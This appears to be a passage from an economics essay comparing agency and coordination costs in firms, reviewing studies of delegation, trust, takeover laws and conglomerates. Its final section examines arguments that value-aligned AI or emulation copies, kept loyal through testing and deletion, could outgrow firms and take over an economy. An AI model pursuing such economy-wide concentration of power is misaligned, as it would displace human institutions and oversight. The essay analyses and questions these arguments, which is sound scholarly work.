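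The consulting raised productivity by 17% in the first year, and within three years the treated firms had opened more plants, although the consulting did not increase the number of brothers an owner could put in charge. An earlier version of *Does Management Matter?* reported that better information allowed owners to leave more decisions to middle managers. An owner who can read yesterday's output and stock figures doesn't have to walk the factory floor to know how the looms are running, which suggests that coordination had been part of the problem. But he can also see from those figures when yarn goes missing, and performance pay gives managers a reason to work harder, so some of the gain may have come from lower agency costs.

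Ilias (2006), in *Families and firms*, studied the surgical instrument industry in Sialkot, Pakistan, and linked its large number of family firms to weak institutions and agency problems in hiring managers. He found that relying on relatives constrained the firms because family size is limited. The Indian owner described the same limit in a different industry.

Larger families may also have more savings to invest and know more buyers, and either could help a firm grow. Brothers who grew up around the workshop need fewer explanations than strangers, which lowers coordination costs. A link between family size and firm size therefore doesn't prove that relatives are valuable mainly because they are loyal.

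Weak institutions also make it harder to deal with other firms. Chaudhry (2011), in *Contracting and Efficiency in the Surgical Goods Cluster of Sialkot, Pakistan*, found that nearly half the firms in her sample would reject an untried supplier who offered a lower price. A workshop owner who distrusts new suppliers has a reason to make more parts himself, while distrust of outside managers is a reason to make fewer. At Coase's margin between making and buying, better courts could therefore make a firm larger or smaller, depending on whether they do more to improve its dealings with managers or with suppliers.

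In the model in *Limits to Firm Growth* (Buera, Sanghi and Shin, 2021), weak contract enforcement keeps firms small and makes relatives better partners than professional managers, because relatives find it easier to keep cooperating. But relatives differ in ability, and a less able manager lowers the value of the others' work.

### Trust and the plant manager

Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, in *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (2012), studied trust in almost 4,000 manufacturing firms with between 100 and 5,000 workers in 12 countries. Interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. A manager who needed approval for a decision but had never been refused it scored 4 out of 5, and one who got it about 80% of the time scored 3. The researchers combined the answers into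 an index of decentralisation. They measured trust by the share of people in the headquarters' region who said in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, that "most people can be trusted".

Firms from more trusting regions gave their plant managers more freedom. A 12-percentage-point rise in trust was associated with a rise in decentralisation of 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.07 after controlling for country, industry, firm size, workers' education and other factors. On the second estimate, moving from Assam in India, where 13% of people trusted others, to Norrland in Sweden, where 76% did, would raise decentralisation by 0.37 standard deviations, a modest effect for such a large difference in trust.

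The researchers expected trust to matter more when the chief executive worked at a different site from the plant manager, because a chief executive on the same site can watch the manager directly. The same 12-point rise in trust went with an increase of 0.11 when the chief executive worked elsewhere and 0.03 when the chief executive worked on site. Both figures are imprecise, and if the two groups of firms are independent, a difference this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

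Trusting regions may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers also compared 422 foreign subsidiaries of multinational companies, using data on how much people in the parent company's country trusted people in the subsidiary's country. French people, for example, trusted Belgians more than they trusted the British, and a French company's Belgian plants typically had more freedom than its British ones. The link between trust and plants' freedom held after the researchers controlled for everything shared by companies from the same country and by plants in the same country.

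The survey question is whether people can be trusted, but a boss may also refuse to delegate to an honest manager if she thinks he will make mistakes. Bloom and colleagues mention this possibility, but their estimate of the effect of trust hardly changed when they controlled for the quality of each firm's management, which makes ability a less likely explanation. People who trust each other may also understand each other better. The link between trust and decentralisation survived controls for a common language and geographical distance, but these don't rule out misunderstandings between people who share a language.

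Domestic firms were also larger in regions with more trust, even among regions of the same country. Bloom and colleagues explain this by adding trust to Garicano's theory. If each plant has one problem a day, and a chief executive takes half a day to solve each problem that reaches her, she can run ten plants when she trusts their managers to settle 80% of the problems and 20 plants when she trusts them with 90%.

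Distrust limits the firm in this example only because her time is limited. If she could handle any number of problems, she could make every decision herself and keep adding plants. Value matching would raise the limit but not remove it, because even perfectly loyal managers would meet some problems they didn't know how to solve.

### How much smaller does poor delegation make firms?

A link between trust and size doesn't tell us how much larger firms would be if delegation worked better. Akcigit and colleagues estimated this by building a model of firms in India and the United States. Each owner has a fixed amount of managing time, T, and divides it equally among the firm's n products. An owner who hires m units of outside management for a product gives it a total of

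e = T/n + αm,

where α is the efficiency of delegation. The profit from each product is proportional to e raised to the power σ, which they put at 0.468.

In the model, an owner who manages alone has less time for each product as he adds more, so ten products earn only about 3.4 times as much as one. Once the firm is large enough to need outside managers, each further product adds the same profit as the last. A firm that can delegate therefore has no maximum size in the model. A low α makes each extra product less profitable, so owners invest less in winning markets from their rivals.

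India has few professional managers, but this alone doesn't show that delegation is difficult there. Indian firms may be small for other reasons, such as a lack of credit, and small firms don't need many managers. In their model, Akcigit and colleagues therefore let India and the United States differ in how easily firms can start and grow, and set these differences to match the sizes and ages of real plants. If Indian firms in the model could delegate as well as American ones but otherwise stayed the same, outside managers would make up about 5% of the workforce. The actual figure was 1.65%, and in the model the difference comes from poor delegation.

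In the experiment with the textile firms, the treated firms produced 9% more than the others after two years, and the researchers chose σ so that better management would have a similar effect on profits in the model. They used data on Indian migrants to the United States to separate the skill of managers from the efficiency of delegation. They then gave each country the other's α and calculated how firm sizes would change.

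| | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Average employees per plant | 42.7 | 2.7 |
| Plants with fewer than five employees | 32.8% | 93.0% |
| Outside managers as a share of employment | 12.5% | 1.65% |
| Estimated efficiency of delegation, α | 0.433 | 0.206 |
| Change in average firm size with the other country's α | −14% | +4% |

If we apply these changes to the average plant, better delegation would raise employment from 2.7 workers to 2.8 in India, while worse delegation would reduce it from 43 to about 37 in the United States. Poor delegation therefore explains very little of the difference in size. About 90% of new Indian firms in the model have no capacity to grow, compared with 40% of American ones, and these firms would never need managers to delegate to. Poor delegation explains more of the difference in income per person between the two countries, at 11%, although the estimate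 was 15% in the 2016 version of the paper.

The American loss is also limited because each firm's competitors would have the same agency problem, as with the perks in Jensen and Meckling's model. If managers' pay stayed the same, giving American firms India's α would cut the profit from each extra product by nearly half. But since all firms would delegate badly, they would want fewer managers, so managers' pay would fall, and rivals would take markets from one another more slowly.

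These figures probably overstate the effect of differences in agency costs. Akcigit and colleagues note that α may be low because managers shirk or courts don't enforce contracts, but also because firms lack good management practices or computers. Value matching would remove the first two problems but leave the others.

They also tested the model's predictions within India. Larger households tended to own larger firms, especially where fewer people trusted others. They estimate that a household twice the size would own a firm about 46% larger in a state where 20% of people trust others, but only about 1% larger in a state where 60% do. We would expect this if owners rely on relatives when they can't trust anyone else. But the evidence that trust makes a difference is statistically weak, and most of these firms are so small that relatives may do much of the production work as well as the managing.

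### Do these results apply to large firms in rich countries?

The Indian owner's problem is unusual in rich countries. In the United States, 91% of people in management jobs are hired employees, compared with 14% in India, where the rest are owners or unpaid relatives. Ford and Walmart could grow without filling their management jobs with relatives. If a hired manager in a rich country steals from the firm, the firm can usually take him to court.

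Better courts may matter more than trust for decentralisation. When Bloom and colleagues included both in their comparison of firms, a one-point improvement on the World Bank's rule-of-law scale, which runs from −2.5 to 2.5, went with a rise of 0.58 in decentralisation. Trust would have to be 63 percentage points higher to go with the same rise, which is the full difference in trust between Assam and Norrland. The rule-of-law score may also reflect other advantages of well-run countries, so this comparison probably overstates the effect of courts alone.

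Trust still mattered within countries, and among multinationals based in countries with good courts. A court can punish theft, but it can't easily tell whether a plant manager rejected a promising machine because it would have meant more work for him. The direction of the result is therefore probably the same in rich countries, though only for conflicts that contracts can't settle. The survey left out firms with more than 5,000 workers, so it provides little evidence about the largest companies.

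The estimated 14% loss for American firms comes from making delegation worse, so it doesn't measure how much larger they would become if their remaining agency problems disappeared. Good courts may already have removed the worst of these problems, in which case value matching would do less for a large American company than for an Indian family firm that wants to expand.

### Cheaper information and cheaper communication

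*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen 2014) examines two kinds of technology that people often treat as one. Some software helps people find information and solve problems themselves, while a company intranet makes it easier to ask someone else. Bloom and his coauthors predicted that the first would give people lower in the hierarchy more decisions to make and the second would give them fewer.

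With the same figures, software that raised the share of problems workers solve from 80% to 90% would let a manager help 20 workers instead of ten. An intranet might instead halve the time he spends on each problem, to a quarter of a day. That would also let him help 20 workers, but the firm would have less reason to train them. If the share they solve fell to 60%, he could help 1/(0.25 × 0.4) = 10 workers, as before, and they would make fewer decisions.

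Bloom and colleagues studied manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Plant managers had more freedom where firms used planning software that combined information from across the business. Production workers had more freedom where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both technologies were also associated with wider spans of control. Intranets were associated with less freedom.

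These are correlations, and firms choose their own software. A company that has already decided to give plant managers more freedom has good reason to buy them better planning tools. Monitoring could also explain some of the results, since headquarters may be more willing to delegate when planning software makes a plant's figures easier to check. But intranets also make it easier to check on people, so monitoring alone doesn't easily explain why the two technologies had opposite effects. Garicano's theory predicted this difference without assuming that anybody was dishonest.

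The study measured who makes decisions and how many people report to each manager. When each manager supervises more people, a firm can employ more people with the same number of managers, or keep the same number of people with fewer managers. These results therefore don't show that better software makes firms larger.

### What happens when firms add a layer

In *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (2015), Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg studied how French manufacturing firms reorganise as they grow. They divided each firm's employees into layers by occupation, and higher layers typically had fewer and better-paid employees. Firms with higher value added, meaning sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services, were more likely to add a layer and less likely to drop one.

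Firms that grew a lot added layers and paid lower average wages in every layer they already had, while firms that grew only a little and kept the same layers paid higher average wages in all of them. Garicano's theory predicts both results. When a firm adds a manager who can solve the hardest problems, the people below her need to know less, so the firm can hire cheaper staff. When it grows without adding anyone at the top, its existing staff must solve more problems themselves, so they need more skill.

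Agency costs could produce the same pattern. A firm may pay above the going rate so that workers have more to lose if it catches them slacking. If it adds managers who watch them more closely, it can pay less. If it grows without adding managers, each supervisor has more people to watch, so the firm may have to pay more to keep them working. Slacking is less of a problem in jobs where output is easy to measure, such as sewing shirts at a fixed rate per shirt. If wages in those jobs fell after the firm added a layer of managers, that would be better evidence that it needed less knowledge from its workers.

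The French results also show that firms can get past a bottleneck by reorganising, as Calvo and Wellisz's model of supervision and Van Zandt's model of resource allocation both allow. They don't show that an extra layer is harmless, because firms that expected to lose more from garbled orders than they would gain from growing probably didn't add one. The firms that did are likely to be those that garbled orders would harm least.

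### A shorter flight to the plant

In *Proximity and Investment* (2013), the economist Xavier Giroud studied what happened at American companies' plants when a new airline route shortened the journey from headquarters. He compared the changes at these plants with changes at plants whose journeys had stayed the same. Investment rose by 8% to 9% at the plants with shorter journeys, and productivity rose by 1.3% to 1.4%.

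Airlines prefer to fly to places where business is growing, so these plants might have expanded anyway. Giroud found similar results when he controlled for local changes and for changes at each company, and when he looked only at routes that opened for reasons less connected with a particular plant, such as a merger between two airlines. Researchers have since found that better air and rail links help distant branches in France and Germany too.

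It is much harder to say why shorter journeys help. The follow-up study *Capital and Labor Reallocation within Firms* lists monitoring, advice and shared knowledge among the possible reasons. Suppose a plant manager asks for 5 million to replace a production line. An executive who visits may prevent an agency cost by finding that the old line works well and the manager just wants a newer one. Or she may solve a coordination problem by finding that the line keeps jamming in a way that nobody had managed to explain in a report.

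An earlier version of the study, *Soft Information and Investment*, found stronger effects at plants where executives at headquarters had less time. This shows that executives' attention is scarce, but they need time both to check on dishonest managers and to listen to honest ones. The rise in investment also has two possible explanations, since executives may spend more on a plant because they now trust the manager's figures or because they understand them better.

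Even if better monitoring caused the whole improvement, each new route would have removed an agency cost of at most about 1.4% of the plant's productivity. If monitoring caused none of it, that 1.4% would be a coordination cost. Researchers could narrow this range by comparing plants whose managers own a large share of the business with plants run by salaried managers. Part-owners have less reason to mislead headquarters, so if shorter flights helped their plants just as much, most of the benefit would probably come from better coordination.

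## Estimates from company accounts and share prices

A manager who owns the whole business pays for all his own waste, so firms like his can serve as a benchmark for others. Ang, Cole and Lin (2000), in *Agency Costs and Ownership Structure*, made this comparison among 1,708 small American corporations, using the ratios of operating expenses to sales and of sales to assets. Suppose two shops each have annual sales of 1 million. If the sole owner of the first spends 400,000 on running it and the hired manager of the second spends 430,000, the extra 30,000, or 3% of sales, would count as an agency cost.

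Measured this way, agency costs were significantly higher at firms managed by an outsider. They fell as the manager's stake grew and rose with the number of non-manager shareholders. This pattern is consistent with Jensen and Meckling's model, in which a founder spends more on perks each time he sells shares.

The extra 30,000 may include coordination costs too. An owner who runs her own shop doesn't have to report to anyone or wait for approval. Owners may also be more likely to hire a manager once the business becomes complicated, and a complicated business costs more to run whoever is in charge. *Vertical and Horizontal Agency Problems in Private Firms* points out that the data came from a voluntary telephone survey. That study covers more than 42,000 British firms and finds that unequal shareholdings create their own agency costs, which are higher when the owners also leave others to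 run the firm. Both studies relate costs to who owns the firm, and a firm can take on more shareholders without growing.

### Managers safe from takeover

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, studied what managers do when shareholders lose some control. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. A raider who bought a large stake without the board's prior approval could not merge with the company or sell its assets for three to five years. Since raiders often paid for takeovers by selling some of the target's assets, the laws came close to giving managers a veto over hostile takeovers.

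Each state's law covered the companies incorporated there, wherever their plants were. So Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare two plants in New York, one belonging to a company incorporated in Delaware and the other to a company incorporated in California. A local recession would affect both plants, but Delaware's 1988 law would affect only the first.

In the protected companies, wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar workers. Companies normally closed or sold about 9% of their plants each year, and the laws lowered this rate by about 2.5 percentage points. The rate at which they built or bought plants, normally nearly 7%, fell by about 2 points. Managers who no longer feared a takeover seem to have avoided difficult decisions about both closing plants and adding them. Productivity also fell, by enough to move a plant in the middle of its industry's ranking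 down a little more than one place in a hundred. Return on capital, which averaged 21%, fell by 0.8 points, but this result nearly disappears when the estimate allows large and small plants to have had different good and bad years.

Employment at the companies fell by an estimated 0.8%, with a margin of error from roughly a 4.5% fall to a 3% rise. A moderate weakening of shareholders' control therefore had little effect on size, at least over the four to ten years of data after each law.

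These figures measure the effect of removing one restraint on managers while boards, large shareholders and bonuses stayed in place, so the full agency cost could be much larger. But investors did not expect the laws to cost them much. Bertrand and Mullainathan cite studies of share prices which found that the companies lost about 0.5% of their value when the laws were introduced. Part of that loss would have gone to workers as higher wages, so not all of it was waste.

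Product competition seems to limit the damage. Giroud and Mueller (2010), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that the same laws significantly reduced operating performance in industries with little competition but had no significant effect in competitive ones. Wages and overheads rose only where competition was weak. This is evidence against Jensen and Meckling, who doubted that product competition restrains managers.

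### What missing debt and spare cash reveal

Other researchers infer the cost of conflict from a company's borrowing. Suppose a company could take out a loan with interest of 10 million a year. Interest is tax-deductible, so at a tax rate of 30% its investors would gain 3 million a year. The chief executive owns 2% of the shares, so he would receive 60,000 of that gain. But he also diverts to himself 1% of the cash left after interest and tax. The loan would reduce that cash by 7 million and cost him 70,000, so he turns it down. A researcher who knows the tax rate and his shareholding can infer how much he diverts from how little the company borrows.

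Morellec, Nikolov and Schürhoff (2012), in *Corporate Governance and Capital Structure Dynamics*, estimated agency costs with a much fuller model, which includes the costs of bankruptcy and of issuing new debt. They used the average level of each firm's debt, how much it varied and how slowly it returned to its usual level. American companies borrow less than such models predict for managers who act in their shareholders' interests. Agency costs averaging 1.5% of the value of the shares were enough to explain the difference. The median was 0.45%, so most companies had mild conflicts between managers and shareholders and a minority had severe ones.

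The example shows how a small conflict of interest can explain a large shortfall in debt. The chief executive gives up 3 million in tax savings for investors to protect 70,000 for himself, because he bears hardly any of the loss. But a loyal manager might turn down the same loan so that the company could pay its staff through a bad year, and if the model understates the danger of debt in such a year, it will wrongly count his caution as an agency cost. Still, the estimates agree with several common measures of how well shareholders can control managers.

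*Agency Conflicts Around the World* (Morellec, Nikolov and Schürhoff, 2017) later applied the approach to 12,652 firms in 14 countries. In this study, a controlling shareholder can take money from the other shareholders, and shareholders together can force concessions from lenders when the firm is close to default. These conflicts lowered the value of the average firm by 5.4%. About 57% of that was a transfer from some investors to others. The remaining 43%, or about 2.3% of the firm's value, was a net loss from distorted financial decisions.

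Reforms that gave small shareholders more say in France and Italy provide a check on the method. After the reforms, the estimated benefits that controlling shareholders took for themselves fell significantly in both countries, while estimates for Britain, Japan and Poland did not change over the same period. The country a firm came from explained at most 2% of the variation in these benefits. That seems low given the earlier evidence on courts and delegation, but all 14 countries belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so the sample includes no firms comparable to the Indian family firms.

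Managers can also keep too much cash, because those who enjoy spending the company's money have a reason to hold on to it when shareholders would prefer a dividend. *Agency Conflicts and Cash* (Nikolov and Whited, 2014) estimated a model with three sources of conflict: managers own few shares, their pay depends on the firm's size, and they consume perks. Perks had the largest effect on how much cash firms held, and size-based pay had a smaller one. An earlier version, which Nikolov presented under the same title, had four sources of conflict and put the typical increase in cash at 22% and the loss to shareholders at about 6%. The model changed before publication, so the 6% is best treated as provisional.

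*Agency Conflicts and Investment* (Elkamhi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the estimate that bears most directly on firm size. In its model, two conflicts between managers and shareholders have opposite effects on investment. Managers delay new projects because these need debt, which reduces the cash that managers can divert. But their pay rises with the size of the firm, which gives them a reason to invest in projects that shareholders would reject. When Elkamhi and colleagues fitted the model to American companies, the second effect was slightly larger. The average firm invested about 7.8% more than it would have without either conflict, and lost about 2.12% of its value.

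If this is right, aligning managers' interests with shareholders' would make the average listed company invest less. If the conflict between them were limiting growth, we would expect it to invest more. Bertrand and Mullainathan did not find that managers push for growth, so the evidence is mixed on whether the conflict makes companies larger or smaller. Both studies also look at companies that have already raised money from outside investors, so they would miss a founder who, like Jensen and Meckling's, stays small to avoid selling shares.

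### The discount on conglomerates

Conflicts between divisions should lower the value of companies that own several unrelated businesses. Berger and Ofek (1995), in *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value*, estimated this loss by comparing each company's value with what its businesses would be worth separately. Suppose a company has annual sales of 200 million from paint and 300 million from food. If companies that only make paint are typically worth 0.8 times their annual sales, and food companies 1.0 times, the two businesses should be worth 160 million and 300 million, or 460 million together. If investors value the whole company at 400 million, it has a diversification discount of 13%.

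Berger and Ofek found an average discount of 13% to 15% among diversified American companies between 1986 and 1991. The discount was smaller when a company's businesses were in related industries. They attributed part of it to overinvestment and to strong businesses subsidising weak ones.

Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000), in *The Cost of Diversity*, explained why headquarters might subsidise a weak division even if it wanted to maximise the company's value. In their model, divisions can work on projects that benefit the whole company or on projects whose returns they can keep for themselves. A division with excellent prospects doesn't want to share its gains with one whose prospects are poor, so it chooses projects whose returns it can keep. Moving money to the weak division makes the two more alike and more willing to cooperate. The investment itself is wasteful, but the company would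 lose more if the divisions fought each other. Unlike the influence costs of lobbying, this misallocation can occur without anyone deceiving headquarters.

Data on American companies from 1980 to 1993 fitted the model. Companies with similar divisions tended to move money towards those with good prospects. As the divisions became less alike, more money went to those with poor prospects, and the companies were worth less.

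A head office that can't tell good prospects from bad might split the money evenly to be safe, which would produce a similar pattern even if every division told the truth. Berger and Ofek's smaller discount for related businesses has the same two explanations. The managers of a paint company probably know more about varnish than about biscuits, and they may also have fewer conflicts when the businesses are related.

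A division's prospects are hard to measure. Researchers usually judge them by the share prices of specialised companies in the same industry, which may differ from the division. Toni Whited showed in 2001 that the resulting measurement errors could account for the apparent misallocation. When she corrected for them, she found no evidence that conglomerates invested inefficiently.

Campa and Kedia (2002), in *Explaining the Diversification Discount*, questioned whether diversification lowers a company's value. Companies choose to diversify, and those with poor prospects in their original business have the most reason to do so. If our paint company was already worth 13% less than its rivals when it bought the food business, the purchase did not cause the discount. Campa and Kedia used three statistical methods to allow for this choice. The discount shrank with all of them, and in some cases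 it became a premium.

Villalonga (2004), in *Diversification Discount or Premium?*, noted that companies decide for themselves how to divide their activities into the segments they report, so one company may report as three segments what another reports as one. She used census records of individual workplaces to define businesses the same way for every company. With these definitions, she found a premium for diversified companies in a sample that showed a discount when she used the companies' own segments.

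Some of the 13% to 15% probably reflects which companies diversify and how they report their activities. Any remainder could arise because divisions are in conflict or because managers at head office understand too little about them, so the figure is not a safe estimate of the cost of conflict alone.

### Managers' pay and hours in meetings

A comparable figure for coordination costs is much harder to find. Researchers can use financial models to detect self-interested managers because they depart from the owners' wishes in a predictable direction, towards less debt or more perks. Honest mistakes leave no consistent shortfall in the accounts, since a misread report may lead a company to build a plant it doesn't need or to cancel one it does.

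Managerial payroll is the most obvious proxy for agency and coordination costs. In *Excess Management Is Costing the U.S. $3 Trillion Per Year*, Hamel and Zanini (2016) calculated that managers, supervisors and administrators made up 17.6% of the American workforce and received nearly 30% of its pay. Both write and advise on cutting bureaucracy, and much of the managerial work they count would be useful in any firm.

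Managers' pay covers both supervision and coordination. When a plant manager checks whether the night shift worked its full eight hours, she is supervising, and that part of her salary is an agency cost. When she moves a delivery because a machine has broken down, she is coordinating. When she asks the night foreman why output fell, she is doing both, and a timesheet could not show how much of the conversation was each. Value matching would save only the time she spends checking on people.

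Managers may also hire more office staff than the company needs. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employment in head offices and similar sites rose by roughly a tenth after the takeover laws, though the estimate is imprecise. Together with the higher white-collar wages, this implies that payroll at these offices grew by about 13% to 17%. A change in state company law can hardly have made the plants that much harder to coordinate, so at least some head-office spending is an agency cost.

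Coordination costs may not show up in payroll either. In the example based on Williamson's model, wages per production worker had almost stopped rising by the time garbled orders turned the firm's profit into a loss.

Time spent in meetings also mixes agency costs with coordination costs. In *How CEOs Manage Time*, Porter and Nohria (2018) tracked 27 chief executives, mostly of large companies, and found that they spent 72% of their working time in meetings. Some of those meetings were for checking on people and others were for coordinating plans. A chief executive also has no more hours when her company doubles in size, so the extra cost takes the form of meetings that never happen and decisions that are delayed, which her diary doesn't record.

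Fewer hours in meetings may even go with worse coordination. *Collaborating During Coronavirus* (DeFilippis and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in data on about three million people, total meeting time fell by 11.5% after that year's lockdowns began. Longqi Yang and colleagues found that remote work at Microsoft in the same period left groups of employees more cut off from one another. Microsoft's staff may have needed those connections less than they thought, but the hours saved don't show whether they did.

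### Which figures can be compared

| Source | What the researchers observed | Estimate | Which cost it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ang and colleagues | Expenses and sales of small firms | Higher with an outside manager | Mostly agency |
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | Plants of firms protected from takeover | Return on capital down 0.8 points | Agency, from losing one restraint |
| Morellec and colleagues, 2012 | Debt of American firms | 1.5% of equity value; median 0.45% | Agency |
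| Morellec and colleagues, 2017 | Debt of firms in 14 countries | 5.4% of firm value, over half of it transfers | Agency, including conflicts with lenders |
| Nikolov, early version | Cash and investment | About 6% of shareholder value | Agency |
| Elkamhi and colleagues | Debt, firm value and managers' pay | 2.12% of firm value | Agency |
| Berger and Ofek | Value of diversified firms | 13% to 15% of firm value | Both, plus selection and reporting |
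| Hamel and Zanini | Pay of managers and administrators | Nearly 30% of all pay | Both |
| Porter and Nohria | Chief executives' diaries | 72% of working time | Both |

The estimates based on debt are the easiest to compare. One puts the net loss at 1.5% of equity, which is about 1.1% of the firm's total value if shares make up three-quarters of that value. The other two estimates of net loss are 2.1% and 2.3%. Their closeness is only mildly reassuring, because the models share many assumptions and may therefore have the same errors.

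None of these estimates can be compared with the 30% for managers' pay. The estimates from debt and cash mainly cover what Jensen and Meckling called the residual loss, and leave out much of what firms spend on monitoring and bonding, whereas the payroll figure for coordination counts what firms spend on avoiding confusion but leaves out the damage from the confusion that remains.

Which cost is larger can depend on how much of their time managers and administrators spend on supervision. Suppose a company is worth 1,000 million and pays these staff 60 million a year. If agency problems reduce its value by 2.12%, the loss is 21 million, or about 1.7 million a year if investors require a return of 8%. Agency costs are this annual loss plus the pay for time spent on supervision, and coordination costs are the rest of the 60 million. If supervision takes a fifth of their time, agency costs are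 13.7 million a year and coordination costs are 48 million. If it takes three-fifths, agency costs are 37.7 million and coordination costs are 24 million. Agency costs become the larger of the two when supervision takes just under half of their time, but the company's accounts don't record that share. These figures exclude any losses from delay and misunderstanding.

The estimates also provide little evidence that agency costs rise with firm size. Nikolov and Whited found that agency conflicts explain little of the large amounts of cash that small firms hold. This might mean that conflicts matter more in bigger firms, but small firms also have other reasons to keep cash. Ang and colleagues found that agency costs rise with the number of outside shareholders, but they studied only small firms. The conglomerate discount is an average difference between companies with one business and companies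 with several, so it doesn't show whether adding a tenth business costs more than adding a second.

In the invented firm that stopped at 80 units, agency costs limited growth even though they were smaller in total than coordination costs. A cost that limits growth may not even appear in the accounts. Suppose a company would lose nothing to agency problems on its first nine businesses but would lose 20% of the value of a tenth. It would probably stop at nine, so its accounts would show no agency cost.

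## The argument that a superorganism could outgrow any firm

Nobody can observe how large a company would grow without internal conflict, because no large company has ever been free of it. Several writers on artificial intelligence think that one could be, once software can do the work of managers and staff. They argue that such an organisation would outgrow any firm run by people and might take over a whole economy. Their argument has four steps:

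1. Conflicts between the people in a firm stop it from growing, even where larger scale would pay.
2. Copies of a single mind can share the same values and keep them.
3. Shared values remove most of the costs of running a large organisation.
4. Without those costs, economies of scale favour the largest organisation, which absorbs the others or drives them out.

The evidence that conflict stops firms from growing is mixed. In most models of shirking and lobbying, the loss per unit levels off as the firm grows. Akcigit and colleagues estimated that American firms would shrink by only 14% if they delegated as badly as Indian ones. Elkamhi and colleagues found that conflict makes the average listed company invest slightly more. The argument's other steps concern organisations that don't exist yet, so they rest mainly on reasoning.

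### Keeping copies loyal

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, made this argument about emulations, software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. A firm could copy an emulation as cheaply as any other program. The copies would start with the same memories and motives, but these would diverge as the copies had different experiences.

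Shulman suggests a way to keep the copies' values the same. An organisation saves the state of an emulation, makes copies from it and tests their loyalty with psychological examinations, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. Every later copy starts with the same motives, so one thorough round of testing covers as many workers as the organisation wants. Each copy works for a short time and agrees to be deleted before its experiences can change its values, and a fresh copy from the saved state replaces it.

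Few people would accept a job on these terms, but the organisation needs to find only one suitable mind. Shulman notes that some people would see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening out if a copy made the night before replaced them. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death.

Deletion also destroys what each copy has learned. Suppose that a fresh copy spends b hours reading its predecessor's notes and runs for T hours in total. Suppose too that drifting values waste an average share dT of its output, because older copies have drifted further. The total loss is

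b/T + dT,

which is smallest when T = √(b/d). If the notes take an hour to read and d is 0.0001, the best lifetime is 100 hours, and the organisation loses 2% of its output. For a long engineering project whose notes take 25 hours to read, the best lifetime is 500 hours and the loss is 10%. The reading looks like a communication problem, but copies whose values never drifted wouldn't need replacing, so the whole loss is an agency cost.

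For longer jobs, Shulman suggests saving a copy again after it has read the notes and making the next workers from that version. This helps when many workers need the same briefing, but not when each has learned something different. Reading the notes takes the same share of output from ten copies as from ten million, so it doesn't by itself limit the organisation's size unless the notes get longer as the organisation grows.

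Some of the other advantages Shulman describes don't depend on size either. An organisation could save an emulation when it was rested and alert and use copies of that state for every short task. This might multiply output severalfold, but an organisation with ten copies could do it as well as one with ten million. It therefore better explains why superorganisms might outcompete ordinary workers than why they would become enormous.

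Larger groups do gain more from experiments in training. An organisation could try different teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best results. If an experiment costs 100 million and raises each worker's output by 1,000 a year, it brings in 10 million a year for a group of 10,000 copies and 1 billion for a group of a million. A small group could try to spread the cost by selling its improved workers to other firms, but Shulman expects buyers to make unlicensed copies, which members of a superorganism would have no wish to do to one another.

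### Workers who want what the chief executive wants

Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, made a similar argument for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any job a person can. In his example, all of a company's workers are AGIs that are "intent-aligned" to the chief executive, meaning that they try to do what the chief executive wants. He expects this to remove almost all of the company's internal "coordination costs". He uses that term for costs caused by differences in values, which are agency costs in the sense used here.

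Dai's list of these costs includes monitoring, auditing, costly signalling and deals that fail because one side hides what it knows. Value matching would remove them. The two van managers, for example, would have no reason to exaggerate what their local customers want.

But Dai also lists "suboptimal Nash equilibria in general", meaning bad outcomes that nobody can improve by changing only his own choice, and some of these would remain even if everyone shared the same values. In the minimum-effort game, even players who care only about the group's total pay do best to pick 1 if they expect somebody else to pick 1. Identical copies have an advantage beyond shared values, because each can reason that the others have the same information and will make the same choice. This advantage weakens as the copies learn different things.

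*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* lists fixed costs, network effects and the gain from merging monopolies in different industries among the economies of scale. Suppose one company makes all the engines and another makes all the cars. An engine costs 20 to make, the car maker's only cost is the engine, and 100 − P people buy a car at price P. The engine maker earns the most by charging 60 per engine. The car maker then charges 80 and sells 20 cars, so the engine maker earns 800 and the car maker earns 400. If they merge and the engine division charges only its cost of 20, the most profitable price for a car is 60. Sales double to 40, and total profit rises from 1,200 to 1,600.

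An ordinary merger could bring the same gain. But if a human ran the engine division and got a bonus based on the division's profits, they would argue for a price closer to 60, whereas a copy with the company's goals would accept 20.

Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything. A reader of his post pointed out that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made many of the same points. Bostrom was more cautious, writing that an AI system "might avoid some of these scale diseconomies" because its parts need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole.

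Patel (2025) goes further than either in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would plan every product, check every software change and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would direct them and absorb what they learned. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", because the copies could exchange their internal representations of ideas instead of putting them into words.

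This firm would therefore have very low coordination costs as well as low agency costs. Achieving both takes much more than shared values. Patel is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms would work. In a footnote, he suggests that AIs may do better to keep communicating in short messages, because compressing an idea forces the sender to work out what matters.

Mega-Sundar would also need time to combine the copies' reports. If it could merge reports only in pairs, 200,000 reports would take at least 18 rounds, however many processors Google bought. At a minute per round, that delay would be 18 minutes, which would matter for few of the decisions Google makes today. It might matter more if Google's rivals were also run by AI and changed their prices every few seconds.

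### The cost of keeping values the same

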